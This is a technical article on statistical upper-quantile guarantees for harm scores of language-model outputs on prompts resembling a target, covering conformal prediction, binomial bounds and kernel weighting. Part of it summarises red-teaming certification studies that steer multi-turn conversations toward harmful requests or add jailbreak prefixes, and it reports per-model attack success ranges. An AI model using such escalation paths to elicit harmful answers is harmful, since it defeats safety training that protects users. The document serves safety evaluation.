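# Distribution-free high-quantile guarantees for model outputs on prompts similar to a target

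## What an upper-quantile guarantee promises

An upper-quantile guarantee consists of a number and a proof that a chosen high share of a model's outputs, say 99%, will score at or below that number on some scale of harm. The idea comes from classical statistics. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed how to set limits that contain most of a population using only a sorted sample, and nuclear engineers still rely on his formula. From the 1990s Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, a closely related way to put error bounds around any model's predictions. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied this family of methods to choosing instructions for large language models.

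A guarantee about all of a chatbot's traffic is of limited use to someone worried about one kind of request. Giving scored prompts more weight the closer they are to the prompt of interest makes the guarantee local. Separate papers contain the parts of this method, but none seems to have combined them for harm ratings around a single prompt, so the combined method has proofs for its parts but no track record.

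### One prompt and its neighbours

Suppose a developer runs a chat model, and a judge, either a person or another model, scores each output from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful. The developer is worried about a prompt that asks which household cleaners are dangerous to combine. The model usually answers with a safety warning, but people will word the question in many ways, and some will ask for quantities. The developer wants to know how harmful the answers get across all these variants.

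The original question is the target prompt, x0. The neighbourhood distribution, Q, is the distribution of prompts that resemble it. The developer's evidence is a calibration set: n prompts, drawn independently from one source distribution P, with one scored output for each. Suppose for now that P and Q coincide, so that the developer has a sample from the neighbourhood itself. (Usually the scored prompts come from all over, which is why the weights become necessary.)

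The upper quantile at level τ is the smallest score such that at least a share τ of outputs score at or below it. At most a share α = 1 − τ of outputs score above it.

Suppose that 98% of the outputs in the neighbourhood score 0.01 and the other 2% score 0.9. The mean is 0.028, which looks excellent, and the 95% quantile is 0.01. But the 99% quantile is 0.9, because only 98% of the outputs score below that. A second model that scores 0.03 on every output has a 99% quantile of 0.03. Most developers would prefer the second model, even though its mean is slightly worse.

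Real scores can have this shape. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most generations from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, have toxicity scores near zero, while 4.2% score above 0.5. The 95% quantile therefore lies below 0.5 and the 99% quantile above it.

The choice of measure can also change what a developer deploys. Zollo and colleagues compared 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message) on 3,500 user queries. They required 95% confidence that the 92.5% quantile of toxicity would not exceed 0.05. The system prompt with the highest average helpfulness broke that limit on held-out queries, and the output at its 92.5% quantile was advice on how to sabotage a roller coaster. The most helpful of the system prompts that passed the quantile test stayed within the limit. The experiment used Flan-T5-XXL, which is long out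 of date, but the statistics do not depend on the model.

### Two guarantees and what is random in each

These guarantees are "distribution-free" and "finite-sample", meaning that they hold for every distribution of the data and at every sample size n, not only as n becomes very large (Hulsman, 2022, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*). Both properties matter for harm scores. Many of these scores are at zero and a few are near one, so a formula that assumes a normal distribution would do badly, and nobody knows the correct distribution to use instead.

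Calibration outputs and future outputs must still be independent draws from the same distribution, so a given prompt must keep producing the same distribution of scores after calibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that, under this assumption, the conformal guarantee holds even when the sample is small and the model fits badly. The bound is then loose, and sometimes infinite.

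Two different promises fit this description, and people confuse them easily. Write B for the bound that the developer computes from the calibration set. The next-output guarantee is

P(next score > B) ≤ α,

where the probability covers everything at once: the n calibration draws and the new draw. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, prove it with an argument about ranks. If all n + 1 scores come independently from one distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. It is therefore among the τ(n + 1) smallest, rounded up to a whole number, with probability at least τ. So the developer sets B to the calibration score at that rank. For τ = 99% this takes at least 99 prompts, and with exactly 99 of them B is the largest score in the set.

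The high-confidence guarantee separates the two sources of chance:

P(B ≥ true τ-quantile) ≥ 1 − δ.

The true quantile is a fixed, unknown number, and only the calibration set is random. Once the developer has drawn that set, B either reaches the quantile or falls short. If B reaches the quantile, at most a share α of all future outputs will exceed B. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, treats this guarantee as validity conditional on the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, use the machine-learning name, "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to α.

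The two guarantees differ more than they seem to. With 99 calibration scores, the largest one satisfies the next-output guarantee at 99%. Yet if the scores have a continuous distribution, this score falls below the true 99% quantile in 0.99^99, or 37%, of calibration sets. This happens because the share of future outputs that stay under B varies from one calibration set to the next. For continuous scores, that share follows a Beta distribution, here with a mean of 99%, and the next-output guarantee constrains only the mean. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) starts from this point. Under the Beta distribution for n = 99, one calibration set in twenty leaves 3% or more of future outputs above the bound.

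A developer who calibrates once and then serves the model for months relies on a single calibration set, so the high-confidence guarantee is the better choice even though it is harder to meet. The next-output guarantee makes more sense when a developer redraws the calibration set often, because good and bad draws can then average out.

Each guarantee implies a version of the other with different parameters. Hulsman shows that any bound with 95% confidence of reaching the 99% quantile also satisfies the next-output guarantee with α = 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.95%. This conversion is crude, because when the bound is one of the sorted calibration scores, the chance that the next output exceeds it is far below 5.95%.

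### The largest of n scores

The simplest high-confidence bound is the largest score in the calibration set. By definition the τ-quantile is the smallest score that at least a share τ of outputs do not exceed, so the share strictly below it is at most τ. The largest of n scores falls short of the quantile only if every one of the n scores does. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability at most τ^n. The largest score is therefore a valid bound with confidence 1 − δ as soon as

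τ^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln τ.

The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution. It also holds when scores are tied, which matters because judges tend to give round numbers.

Solving the inequality gives the minimum number of calibration prompts. The table sets the results beside the minimum for the next-output guarantee.

| Quantile level τ | Next-output guarantee | High-confidence, 95% | High-confidence, 99% |
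|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the minimum number of prompts is close to 3/α. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 50% more prompts, while moving the quantile from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as many. With fewer prompts than the minimum, however the scores are rearranged, the developer can report only the top of the scale, 1.0, which is true but uninformative.

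Methods based on averages need much more data. Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. With that formula, the developer would need nearly 15,000 calibration prompts, instead of 299, to certify the 99% quantile at 95% confidence. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounded a quantile of an image classifier's loss on MS-COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. The actual value was 0.132. A method designed for the mean gave a bound of 0.968, while a single sorted loss value gave 0.166.

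Nuclear engineers commonly run a reactor simulation 59 times with randomly varied inputs and take the worst result as a limit for the 95% quantile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that this result tends to overshoot the true 95th percentile substantially. Some overshoot is inherent in the method, because the largest of 59 draws from a continuous distribution exceeds 98.3% of the population on average, and the largest of 299 exceeds 99.7%.

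Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, raise a different objection. They simulated the procedure on a skewed distribution with a known 95% quantile of 27.7. Their first sample of 58 draws had a maximum of about 45. They then drew 1,000 more samples of the same size, and 949 of the maxima exceeded the true quantile, almost exactly as the formula predicts. But these maxima ranged from 22.6 to 132, and 224 of them were higher than the first sample's. Pál and Makai call this a weakness and ask for a larger safety margin.

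The complaint is fair as a point about stability, because repeating the calibration once gives an even chance of a higher bound. It does not count against the guarantee, which concerns the quantile rather than the largest value in some later sample.

### Letting some scores lie above the bound

With more calibration prompts the developer can use a lower and steadier score than the maximum. Let k be the number of calibration scores ranked above the bound, so that B is the (k + 1)-th largest. B falls short of the τ-quantile only if at most k of the n scores reach that quantile. Each score reaches it with probability at least α. The chance of a shortfall is therefore at most the binomial probability of k or fewer successes in n trials, and the bound is valid when

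Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n−j) ≤ δ, summed over j = 0, …, k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the largest k that satisfies the inequality. When k = 0, the inequality reduces to τ^n ≤ δ.

For the 99% quantile at 95% confidence, the rule allows one score above the bound from n = 473 and two from n = 628. At n = 1,000 it allows four, so the bound is the fifth-largest score. The next-output rule at n = 1,000 picks the tenth-largest, which for continuous scores falls below the true quantile in 46% of calibration sets. (These figures are calculations from the formula, not published results.)

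Solving the same inequality for α instead of k gives the Clopper–Pearson bound of 1934. The developer fixes a harm threshold in advance, counts the scores above it, and finds the largest exceedance probability compatible with a count that low. If none of 299 scores exceeds 0.4, the developer has 95% confidence that at most 1% of outputs in the neighbourhood exceed 0.4. Park and colleagues base their method on this approach. Pál and Makai recommend a closely related method, which they call the sign test, for reactors, where the engineering limit is set before the simulation runs.

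Recent work on language models applies Clopper–Pearson bounds to related questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a single, fixed prompt produces a harmful output. *BEAVER* (2025) covers a distribution of prompts, but its headline results are lower bounds on the risk, and a developer who wants reassurance needs an upper bound. In *BEAVER*'s privacy test, each of five models had a probability above 10% of outputting an address from a leaked set of Enron data in at least 42% of adversarial contexts, with 95% confidence.

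The binomial rule is valid for one system and one quantile level, both chosen before anyone looks at the calibration scores. A developer who compares 20 system prompts on the same calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest bound has 20 chances to get a bound that is too low by luck. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this, but raises the minimum for the 99% quantile from 299 prompts to 597. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) makes this kind of correction when it selects among candidate prompts. Choosing the quantile level afterwards requires a smaller correction, at least in the photograph experiment of Snell and colleagues, where a bound valid at all levels simultaneously was 0.179, compared with 0.166 for a single level.

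### Outputs above the quantile, and the worst prompt

A bound on the 99% quantile doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% of outputs are. If five in every thousand outputs of the dull model that always scores 0.03 were changed to score 1.0, the 99% quantile would still be 0.03, but the average over the worst 1% would rise from 0.03 to about 0.5. That average is called the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Snell and colleagues can bound it too, but less tightly. Their best bound on the photographs was 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207.

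The number of requests also matters. The 1% of outputs that the bound does not cover amounts to 10,000 outputs in a million requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives deployment to hundreds of millions of users as a reason to estimate rare harms.

The guarantee applies to the neighbourhood as a whole, not to each prompt in it. Suppose Q spreads evenly over 200 wordings of the question about cleaners, and one of them always draws the worst possible answer, scored 1.0. That wording accounts for 0.5% of outputs, which is within the 1% allowance, so the 99% quantile can stay at 0.03 even though everyone who uses that wording gets the worst answer. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) describes the general problem: coverage that holds on average over inputs can differ locally, and no method can guarantee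 it for each input from finite data without assumptions about the distribution. Raising τ to 99.9% would expose this wording but require 2,995 calibration prompts from the neighbourhood, and a wording ten times rarer would still fit within the new 0.1% allowance.

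## Turning similarity to a target prompt into weights

The bounds so far assume that the calibration prompts come from the target's neighbourhood. But a developer with 10,000 scored outputs probably took the prompts from general traffic or a safety benchmark, and only a small fraction of them will concern household cleaners. To use the whole collection, the developer has to decide how much each scored prompt should count towards a guarantee about the target.

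### From text to a kernel value

The usual starting point is an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers (its embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer embeds the target prompt and every calibration prompt with the same model, then compares each calibration prompt's embedding with the target's. One common measure is the straight-line distance, d. Another is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. For embeddings of length 1, either measure can be computed from the other, because d² = 2 × (1 − cosine similarity).

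A kernel turns the distance into a number that is large near the target and small far away. Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, give two common choices. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x0) = exp(−d² / 2h²),

where the analyst chooses the bandwidth h. The box kernel equals 1 when d is at most h, and 0 otherwise.

If the bandwidth h of a Gaussian kernel is too large, many loosely related prompts can together outweigh a few close ones, even though each gets little weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a collection holds 20 close rewordings of the target, each with a cosine similarity of 0.95, and 9,000 loosely related prompts, each with a similarity of 0.5. With h = 0.3, each rewording gets k = 0.57 and each loosely related prompt gets only 0.004. The rewordings then total about 11 and the others about 35, so the loosely related prompts have three quarters of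 the weight. With h = 0.2, the rewordings have over 99% of it. A developer can avoid the problem by setting k to zero beyond some distance, or can at least check which prompts have most of the weight.

Embeddings are convenient, but any non-negative function of the prompt's text can supply the weights, such as the output of a topic classifier. The guarantee holds for whatever neighbourhood the kernel defines. If the embedding model is poor, the guarantee still holds, but it covers prompts that may not resemble the target.

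### The neighbourhood as a reweighted source

The guarantee needs a distribution of prompts, and so far the kernel only attaches a number to each one. Hore and Barber make the connection by reweighting the source distribution P. For any set A of prompts, the neighbourhood distribution Q has

Q(A) = E_P[k(X, x0) · 1{X ∈ A}] / E_P[k(X, x0)].

Here E_P is the average over prompts X from the source, and 1{X ∈ A} is 1 if X belongs to A and 0 if it doesn't. If the source produces two prompts equally often and one has twice the kernel value, that prompt is twice as likely under Q. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it has to be greater than zero, which means that the source must produce at least some prompts near the target. The weight, the ratio of a prompt's probability under Q to its probability under P, is therefore

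w(x) = k(x, x0) / E_P[k(X, x0)].

The developer doesn't know the denominator, since it averages over every prompt the source could ever produce. Fortunately the bounds use only each prompt's share of the total weight, and in that share the unknown constant cancels:

w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xⱼ) = k(xᵢ, x0) / Σ k(xⱼ, x0).

Hore and Barber also note that multiplying the reweighting function by any positive constant leaves the distribution Q unchanged. So the developer only has to compute the kernel values.

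A box kernel gives equal weight to every prompt within the radius and zero weight to the rest, so the developer can discard the prompts outside the radius and apply the unweighted rules to those inside. This works because, if m of the n calibration prompts fall within the radius, those m are independent draws from Q. The minimum of 299 prompts for the 99% quantile then applies to m instead of n.

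### A pool of 10,000 scored prompts

Suppose the developer has scored one output for each of 10,000 prompts from general traffic, and uses a kernel with three values. The 200 rewordings of the question about cleaners get k = 1, the 800 questions about related hazards get k = 0.25, and the other 9,000 prompts get k = 0. The kernel values add up to 200 × 1 + 800 × 0.25 = 400.

| Group | Prompts | k | Share of total weight, per prompt | Share of total weight, whole group |
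|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings | 200 | 1 | 0.25% | 50% |
| Related hazards | 800 | 0.25 | 0.0625% | 50% |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewordings have half of the total weight, although the related questions outnumber them four to one. Four rewordings have the same combined weight as sixteen related questions, 1% of the total.

The example also shows why graded weights are useful. A box kernel that kept only the 200 rewordings would fall short of the 299 prompts needed to bound the 99% quantile with 95% confidence. The largest of 200 scores is a 95%-confidence bound only for quantiles up to about 98.5%. A wider box would keep all 1,000 prompts, which is more than enough, but four fifths of them would be questions about other hazards. The stepped kernel uses all 1,000 scores and still puts half of Q on the rewordings, but because the weights are unequal, those scores count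 for less than 1,000 equally weighted ones.

### What the neighbourhood inherits from the source

Because Q reweights P, it can only contain prompts that P contains. If the source has no Spanish prompts, the neighbourhood has none either, however close a Spanish version of the question about cleaners would be to the target. The same is true if the source has no prompts that begin with a jailbreak, a text written to get around the model's safety training. The bound doesn't cover these missing prompts, and their absence can't be detected from the weights.

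Among prompts with the same kernel value, the neighbourhood Q also keeps the relative frequencies of the source P. If nineteen out of twenty people who ask about mixing cleaners are worried parents and the twentieth wants to make a gas, the neighbourhood has roughly that mixture. A benchmark written by people trying to break the model would give a very different one. Two developers with different sources could therefore get different quantiles for the same model, target and kernel, and both would be correct. Ordinary traffic is the right source for a guarantee about ordinary use, but it is probably too mild for a guarantee about attackers.

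### Real prompts without scores, and generated variants

With a kernel, the analyst knows the weights exactly, up to the constant that cancels. Sometimes, though, the developer cares about a population of prompts that no kernel describes. Suppose a poison-control charity wants to deploy the model and has collected thousands of its callers' questions, but nobody has scored any answers to them. Q is then the distribution those questions come from, and the developer has to estimate the weights by comparing the questions with the calibration prompts. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach for shifts between whole domains. It estimates the ratio of the two distributions from embeddings, on the grounds that estimating it from raw text would be infeasible. Estimating the weights introduces errors that a chosen kernel doesn't have.

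If the developer can run the model on the charity's questions and pay for the scoring, doing so is simpler than weighting. The scored questions are then a sample from Q, so the unweighted rules apply.

The same is true when a program generates the neighbourhood. The developer writes a program that produces a random variant of the target prompt, and lets Q be the distribution of its output. The developer then runs the model on as many variants as the bound requires and scores the results. With 299 fresh variants, the developer needs neither weights nor 10,000 scored prompts.

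*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) studies how consistently models refuse paraphrases of the same request, using a procedure that a developer could adapt. The procedure generates five paraphrases of each seed prompt by changing words, register or the strength of keywords. It keeps a paraphrase if its embedding similarity to the seed is at least 0.60, its character overlap with the seed is at most 0.90, and the paraphrase itself passes a safety check. Filters like these are statistically valid if the developer applies them to each variant before scoring anything, because Q is then the distribution of variants that pass. However, a harm guarantee should probably leave out the safety check, since it may remove the variants the developer is worried about. The developer should also request each variant separately, because a language model that writes five in one reply tends to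 avoid repeating itself, so the variants are no longer independent.

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models respond differently to prompts that mention different demographic groups. It keeps the prompts fixed and uses a generator to add random prefixes, including random token strings and mixtures of known jailbreaks. Its statistical argument holds for any generator whose draws are independent and identically distributed.

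Fresh sampling is the better choice when the model and the judge are both available and cheap to run. Its drawback is that a program writes the variants instead of users. A language model asked to rephrase the question about cleaners will mostly produce tidy sentences, with few of the typos, backstories and half-finished thoughts of real users. Reweighting keeps the users' own wording. It also makes sense when the scores come from expensive human experts, or when the developer wants guarantees around many targets from a single collection.

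### Certificates for conversations

The most developed examples of fresh sampling for harm concern conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bounded the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer at some point in a five-question conversation. They started with 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, a publicly available safety benchmark. Of these, 28 were about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Three language models then wrote less harmful questions about people or books related to each request. For a request about explosives, for instance, the questions could be about Alfred Nobel's life and work. After removing duplicates, Wang and colleagues kept 100 questions per request.

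They arranged the 100 questions as a graph and linked two questions whenever the cosine similarity of their embeddings lay between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit keeps linked questions on related subjects, and the upper limit excludes near-duplicates. Each conversation is a random selection of five different questions from this graph, in one of four ways:

- random questions, regardless of the links, each with a 20% chance of a jailbreak in front of it;
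- a path along the links, with an end point anywhere in the graph;
- a path that ends at a question whose similarity to the harmful request is itself between 0.4 and 0.8;
- an adaptive path, which tends to move towards the harmful request when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

For each request and each kind of conversation, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median limits for the cybercrime requests.

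| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Path ending near the request |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

All of these models have since had successors, so the differences between the columns are more useful here than the ranking. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from random questions with jailbreaks to paths that end near the request raised the lower limit from about 3% to about 20%, with the same 100 questions and the same judge. For DeepSeek-R1, the same change lowered it. The choice of Q can change the result about as much as the choice of model, so a certificate means little without a description of the distribution used.

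Nova Premier's 7.1% is also the lowest upper limit this design can give, since it corresponds to zero catastrophic conversations in 50. To lower the same interval's upper limit to 1%, Wang and colleagues would have needed 368 conversations without a failure. Fifty are enough to show that a model is dangerous, which was their main purpose, but far too few for reassurance at the 99% level.

The similarity limits seem to matter less. Wang and colleagues varied the upper limit from 0.7 to 1.0 and the lower one from 0.2 to 0.5, and the bounds did not change much. This is weak evidence, because the test used one model and one harmful request, and with 50 conversations the interval is so wide that only a large effect would be visible. Regardless of this result, a developer who wants a guarantee around a target prompt should drop the upper limit, because it excludes near-duplicates, the prompts most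 similar to the target.

Random selection from 100 questions can produce about nine billion different conversations, and the certificate covers all of them. But they all use the same 100 questions, which language models wrote.

### Programs that define the neighbourhood

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a small programming language. A Lumos program describes how to draw one random prompt from a graph, what to send to the model and how to judge the answer. Lumos runs the program as many times as the user requests and computes the interval. Chaudhary and colleagues rewrote the conversation certificates in Lumos, and they changed only a few lines to switch from a plain path to an adaptive one. A short program also gives outsiders an exact definition of Q to inspect, unlike a phrase such as "prompts resembling the target".

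The programmer gives each item a non-negative number, and Lumos divides by the total to get the probabilities for drawing. As with a kernel, the programmer doesn't need to work out the normalising constant. A developer could do the same for the question about cleaners by drawing prompts from a large unscored pool with probability proportional to k, and scoring only the ones drawn. From the pool of 10,000 above, about half of the draws would be rewordings. Some prompts would be drawn more than once, and the model would have to produce a new output each time. The developer would need only a few hundred scores instead of 10,000, but the guarantee would then apply to the pool and not to the wider traffic it came from.

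The proofs require independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that, in practice, every outside tool, including the judge, must start each run with no memory of earlier ones and must treat the same input the same way throughout. Steps within a run may depend on each other, so later prompts in a conversation can respond to the model's earlier answers. A judge that sees all the outputs in one long chat violates these requirements, as does a commercial model that its provider updates partway through.

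Their new experiments test models that answer questions about images. They generated 200 simulated scenes for each combination of three driving tasks and two kinds of weather. In one task the road was always clear for a right turn, and the model had to say whether a turn was possible. In clear weather, Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, was right with a probability between 78% and 88%. In heavy rain the interval was 3% to 10%. Rain sometimes helped. When asked whether to brake, LLaVA-1.5-7B, another small model, went from 19–30% in clear weather to 58–71% in rain.

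Most people would say that the same junction with and without rain belongs in one neighbourhood. If so, the failure rate for that neighbourhood depends almost entirely on the proportion of cases with rain. That proportion comes from the source distribution if the neighbourhood is defined by a kernel, but the programmer has to choose it if a generator is used.

### Fixing the neighbourhood before looking at the scores

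The proofs assume Q is fixed. Hore and Barber therefore limit the simple methods, which keep only the prompts in one set or reweight to one shifted distribution, to cases where the set or shift is known in advance. A developer who adjusts the kernel, the radius or the target after seeing the scores can get a low bound for almost any model.

Suppose 2% of outputs near the target score above 0.5, at random, whatever the exact wording. The 99% quantile is then above 0.5. If the developer fixes the neighbourhood first and it contains 299 scored prompts, the chance that none of them scores above 0.5 is 0.98^299, or 0.24%. Now suppose the developer starts with 320 prompts, reads the six or so that drew harmful answers, and decides they weren't really about household cleaners. The reasons sound plausible, since one prompt mentioned a swimming pool and another a school laboratory. About 314 prompts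 remain, all with low scores, so the formula gives a bound below 0.5 nearly every time, even though the redrawn neighbourhood still produces harmful answers 2% of the time.

Choosing the target after seeing the scores causes the same problem as keeping the best of 20 system prompts. If 20 separate neighbourhoods each have 299 scored prompts and the same continuous score distribution, the lowest of the 20 bounds falls below the true 99% quantile 64% of the time.

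The easiest safeguard is to split the data. The developer can use one batch of prompts and their scores to choose an embedding model, a kernel and a radius, and then compute the bound from a batch not used for those choices.

With a box kernel, the developer can also guarantee enough prompts without a second batch by deciding beforehand to set the radius at the distance of the 300th-nearest calibration prompt and keep the 299 nearer ones. This rule uses the prompts' texts but not their scores. If no two distances are equal, then, given that radius, the 299 prompts are still independent draws from the part of P inside it. However, the developer learns how wide the neighbourhood is only after collecting the prompts, and in a sparse region it may be too wide to be of interest.

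### Several targets from one calibration set

A developer who wants high-confidence bounds around several targets can divide δ among them, as with several system prompts. If the bound for target j fails with probability at most δⱼ, the probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the δⱼ. This union bound holds even when the neighbourhoods overlap and share scored prompts. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues used it in a privacy test with 50 prompts per program, where they estimated a lower and an upper limit on the average probability that a model keeps an email address private. Both limits came from the same prompts and both had to hold, so they allotted δ/2 to each. Averaged over ten programs, the limits for Qwen-3 4B were 52% and 76%, so the model revealed the address at least 24% of the time.

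For a fixed total δ, the minimum number of prompts needed within each target's radius grows with the logarithm of the number of targets. With a box kernel, the 99% quantile and a total δ of 5%, the minimum is 299 prompts for one target, 459 each for five, 528 each for ten and 757 each for a hundred. A hundred times as many targets therefore require only about two and a half times as many prompts around each. The harder part is finding that many scored prompts near every one of a hundred targets.

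The shares don't have to be equal. The developer could reserve 4% for the question about cleaners and give 0.1% to each of ten less worrying targets. The main target would then need 321 prompts and each of the others 688. A developer who can't decide between five radii can split δ in the same way. If they treat the radii as five targets and give each a δ of 1%, all five bounds hold at once with 95% confidence, so they can look at the scores before picking the radius that gives the most useful result.

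## A bound for the next output: weighted conformal prediction

Once every scored prompt has a kernel value, the developer can compute a bound. The unweighted rules are enough for a box kernel, but a graded kernel needs a rule that handles unequal weights. For the next-output guarantee, that rule is weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019.

### The unweighted rule as a quantile

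The rank argument behind the unweighted next-output rule requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. In most applications, the score measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and "split" conformal prediction fits the predictor on separate data so that the calibration scores remain exchangeable with the new one. A developer who chooses a harm judge before calibration can skip this fitting step.

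The unweighted rule can also be written as a quantile, which makes it easy to add weights. Each of the n calibration scores gets probability 1/(n + 1), and a score of infinity gets the remaining 1/(n + 1). The bound is the τ-quantile of this distribution. The infinite score stands for the new score, which the developer hasn't seen and therefore treats as the worst possible. On a harm scale that ends at 1.0, an infinite bound means 1.0.

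An example in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows why the share at infinity is necessary. With ten equally weighted scores and a 90% target, leaving it out makes the ninth-smallest score the bound. If the scores are continuous, the next score falls within that bound with probability only 9/11, or 82%. Including the share raises the bound to the tenth-smallest score and the probability to 10/11, or 91%.

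### Adding the weights

The unweighted rule fails when the calibration prompts come from general traffic and the next prompt comes from the target's neighbourhood. Suppose that 4% of the 200 rewordings in the pool of 10,000 prompts get answers scored above 0.7, and no other prompts do. Only eight outputs in the pool exceed 0.7, so the unweighted 99% bound is at most 0.7. But rewordings make up half of the neighbourhood, so 2% of its outputs exceed 0.7, twice the 1% that a 99% bound allows.

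Tibshirani and colleagues replace the equal shares with shares proportional to the weights, and they include the new prompt's weight in the total. For a new prompt x, calibration prompt i gets the share

pᵢ = k(xᵢ, x0) / [Σ k(xⱼ, x0) + k(x, x0)],

where the sum runs over the n calibration prompts. The rest, k(x, x0) divided by the same total, goes to infinity. The bound B(x) is the smallest calibration score t such that the scores up to and including t have a combined share of at least τ. If no score qualifies, the bound is infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues derive this rule for any known ratio between two distributions. They suggest kernel weights around a fixed centre in their closing discussion, and point out that a new centre needs a new calculation.

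In practice it is easier to start from the highest score and work down. Write W for the sum of the calibration prompts' kernel values. Rearranging the definition, the scores above the bound can have a combined kernel value of at most

αW − (1 − α) k(x, x0).

In the pool of 10,000, W is 400. For a 99% bound and a new prompt that is a rewording (k = 1), the limit is 4 − 0.99 = 3.01. Suppose the highest scores among prompts with positive weight are as follows.

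| Score | Group | k | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Related hazard | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Rewording | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.85 | Rewording | 1 | 2.25 |
| 0.80 | Related hazard | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.74 | Related hazard | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 0.70 | Rewording | 1 | 3.75 |
| 0.66 | Rewording | 1 | 4.75 |

The bound is 0.70, the first score at which the running total exceeds the limit. If the new prompt is a question about a related hazard, with k = 0.25, the limit rises to 3.7525 and the bound falls to 0.66.

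### One threshold for the whole neighbourhood

The bound B(x) changes with each new prompt x. A developer who wants to report a single number can instead always use the largest kernel value that any prompt could have, which is 1 for the kernels described here. A larger kernel value lowers the limit, which can only raise the bound. The resulting threshold is therefore at least as high as B(x) for every prompt x in the neighbourhood, so the guarantee still holds. In the example the threshold is 0.70, which is slightly looser than B(x) for the related questions.

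This step follows directly from the theorem, but Tibshirani and colleagues don't take it and instead use each new point's own weight. Leaving out the share at infinity would also produce a single threshold, but the guarantee would then fail, as the example with ten scores shows.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- the n calibration prompts are independent draws from P;
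- the new prompt is an independent draw from Q;
- a given prompt has the same distribution of scores in both cases (score stability);
- P can produce every prompt that Q can.

Under these assumptions, B(x) satisfies the next-output guarantee:

P(next score > B(x)) ≤ α.

The guarantee holds however large the weights are.

To see why it holds, imagine that someone shuffles the n + 1 prompts together with their scores and removes the labels, so that nobody can tell which pair is the new one. If all the pairs came from P, each would be the new one with probability 1/(n + 1). Here the new pair comes from Q. Write zᵢ for the i-th prompt with its score, and p and q for the densities of such pairs under P and Q. If pair i is the new one, the joint density of the collection is

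q(zᵢ) · Π p(zⱼ) over j ≠ i, which equals w(xᵢ) · Π p(zⱼ) over all j.

This step needs score stability, which means that the density of the score given the prompt is the same under P and Q. The density of a pair is the density of the prompt times this conditional density, so the conditional density cancels in q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ) and leaves only w(xᵢ). The remaining product is the same whichever pair is new, so the probability that pair i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. In the pool, a rewording is four times as likely to be the new prompt as a question about a related hazard.

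Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. It means that the joint density is the product of one weight factor for each observation and a common factor that does not depend on the observations' order.

Given the shuffled collection, the new score is a random draw from the n + 1 scores with known probabilities. By the definition of a quantile, it is at or below the weighted τ-quantile of those scores with probability at least τ. The developer can't compute that quantile because it depends on the new score. Replacing the new score with infinity gives B(x), which is at least as large, so the guarantee still holds. It holds for every shuffled collection, so it also holds on average over them.

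The proof gives no general limit on how conservative the bound can be. In the unweighted case without ties, the next score stays within the bound with probability at most τ + 1/(n + 1), so the bound can't be much higher than necessary. With weights, a single prompt can have a large share of the total weight, and Tibshirani and colleagues see no useful upper limit without further conditions on the weights.

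### When the bound is infinite

The bound is infinite exactly when the share at infinity is larger than α. For the single threshold, this means the bound is finite exactly when the calibration prompts' kernel values add up to at least (1 − α)/α. That minimum is 99 for a 99% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound, which are also the minimum sample sizes without weights.

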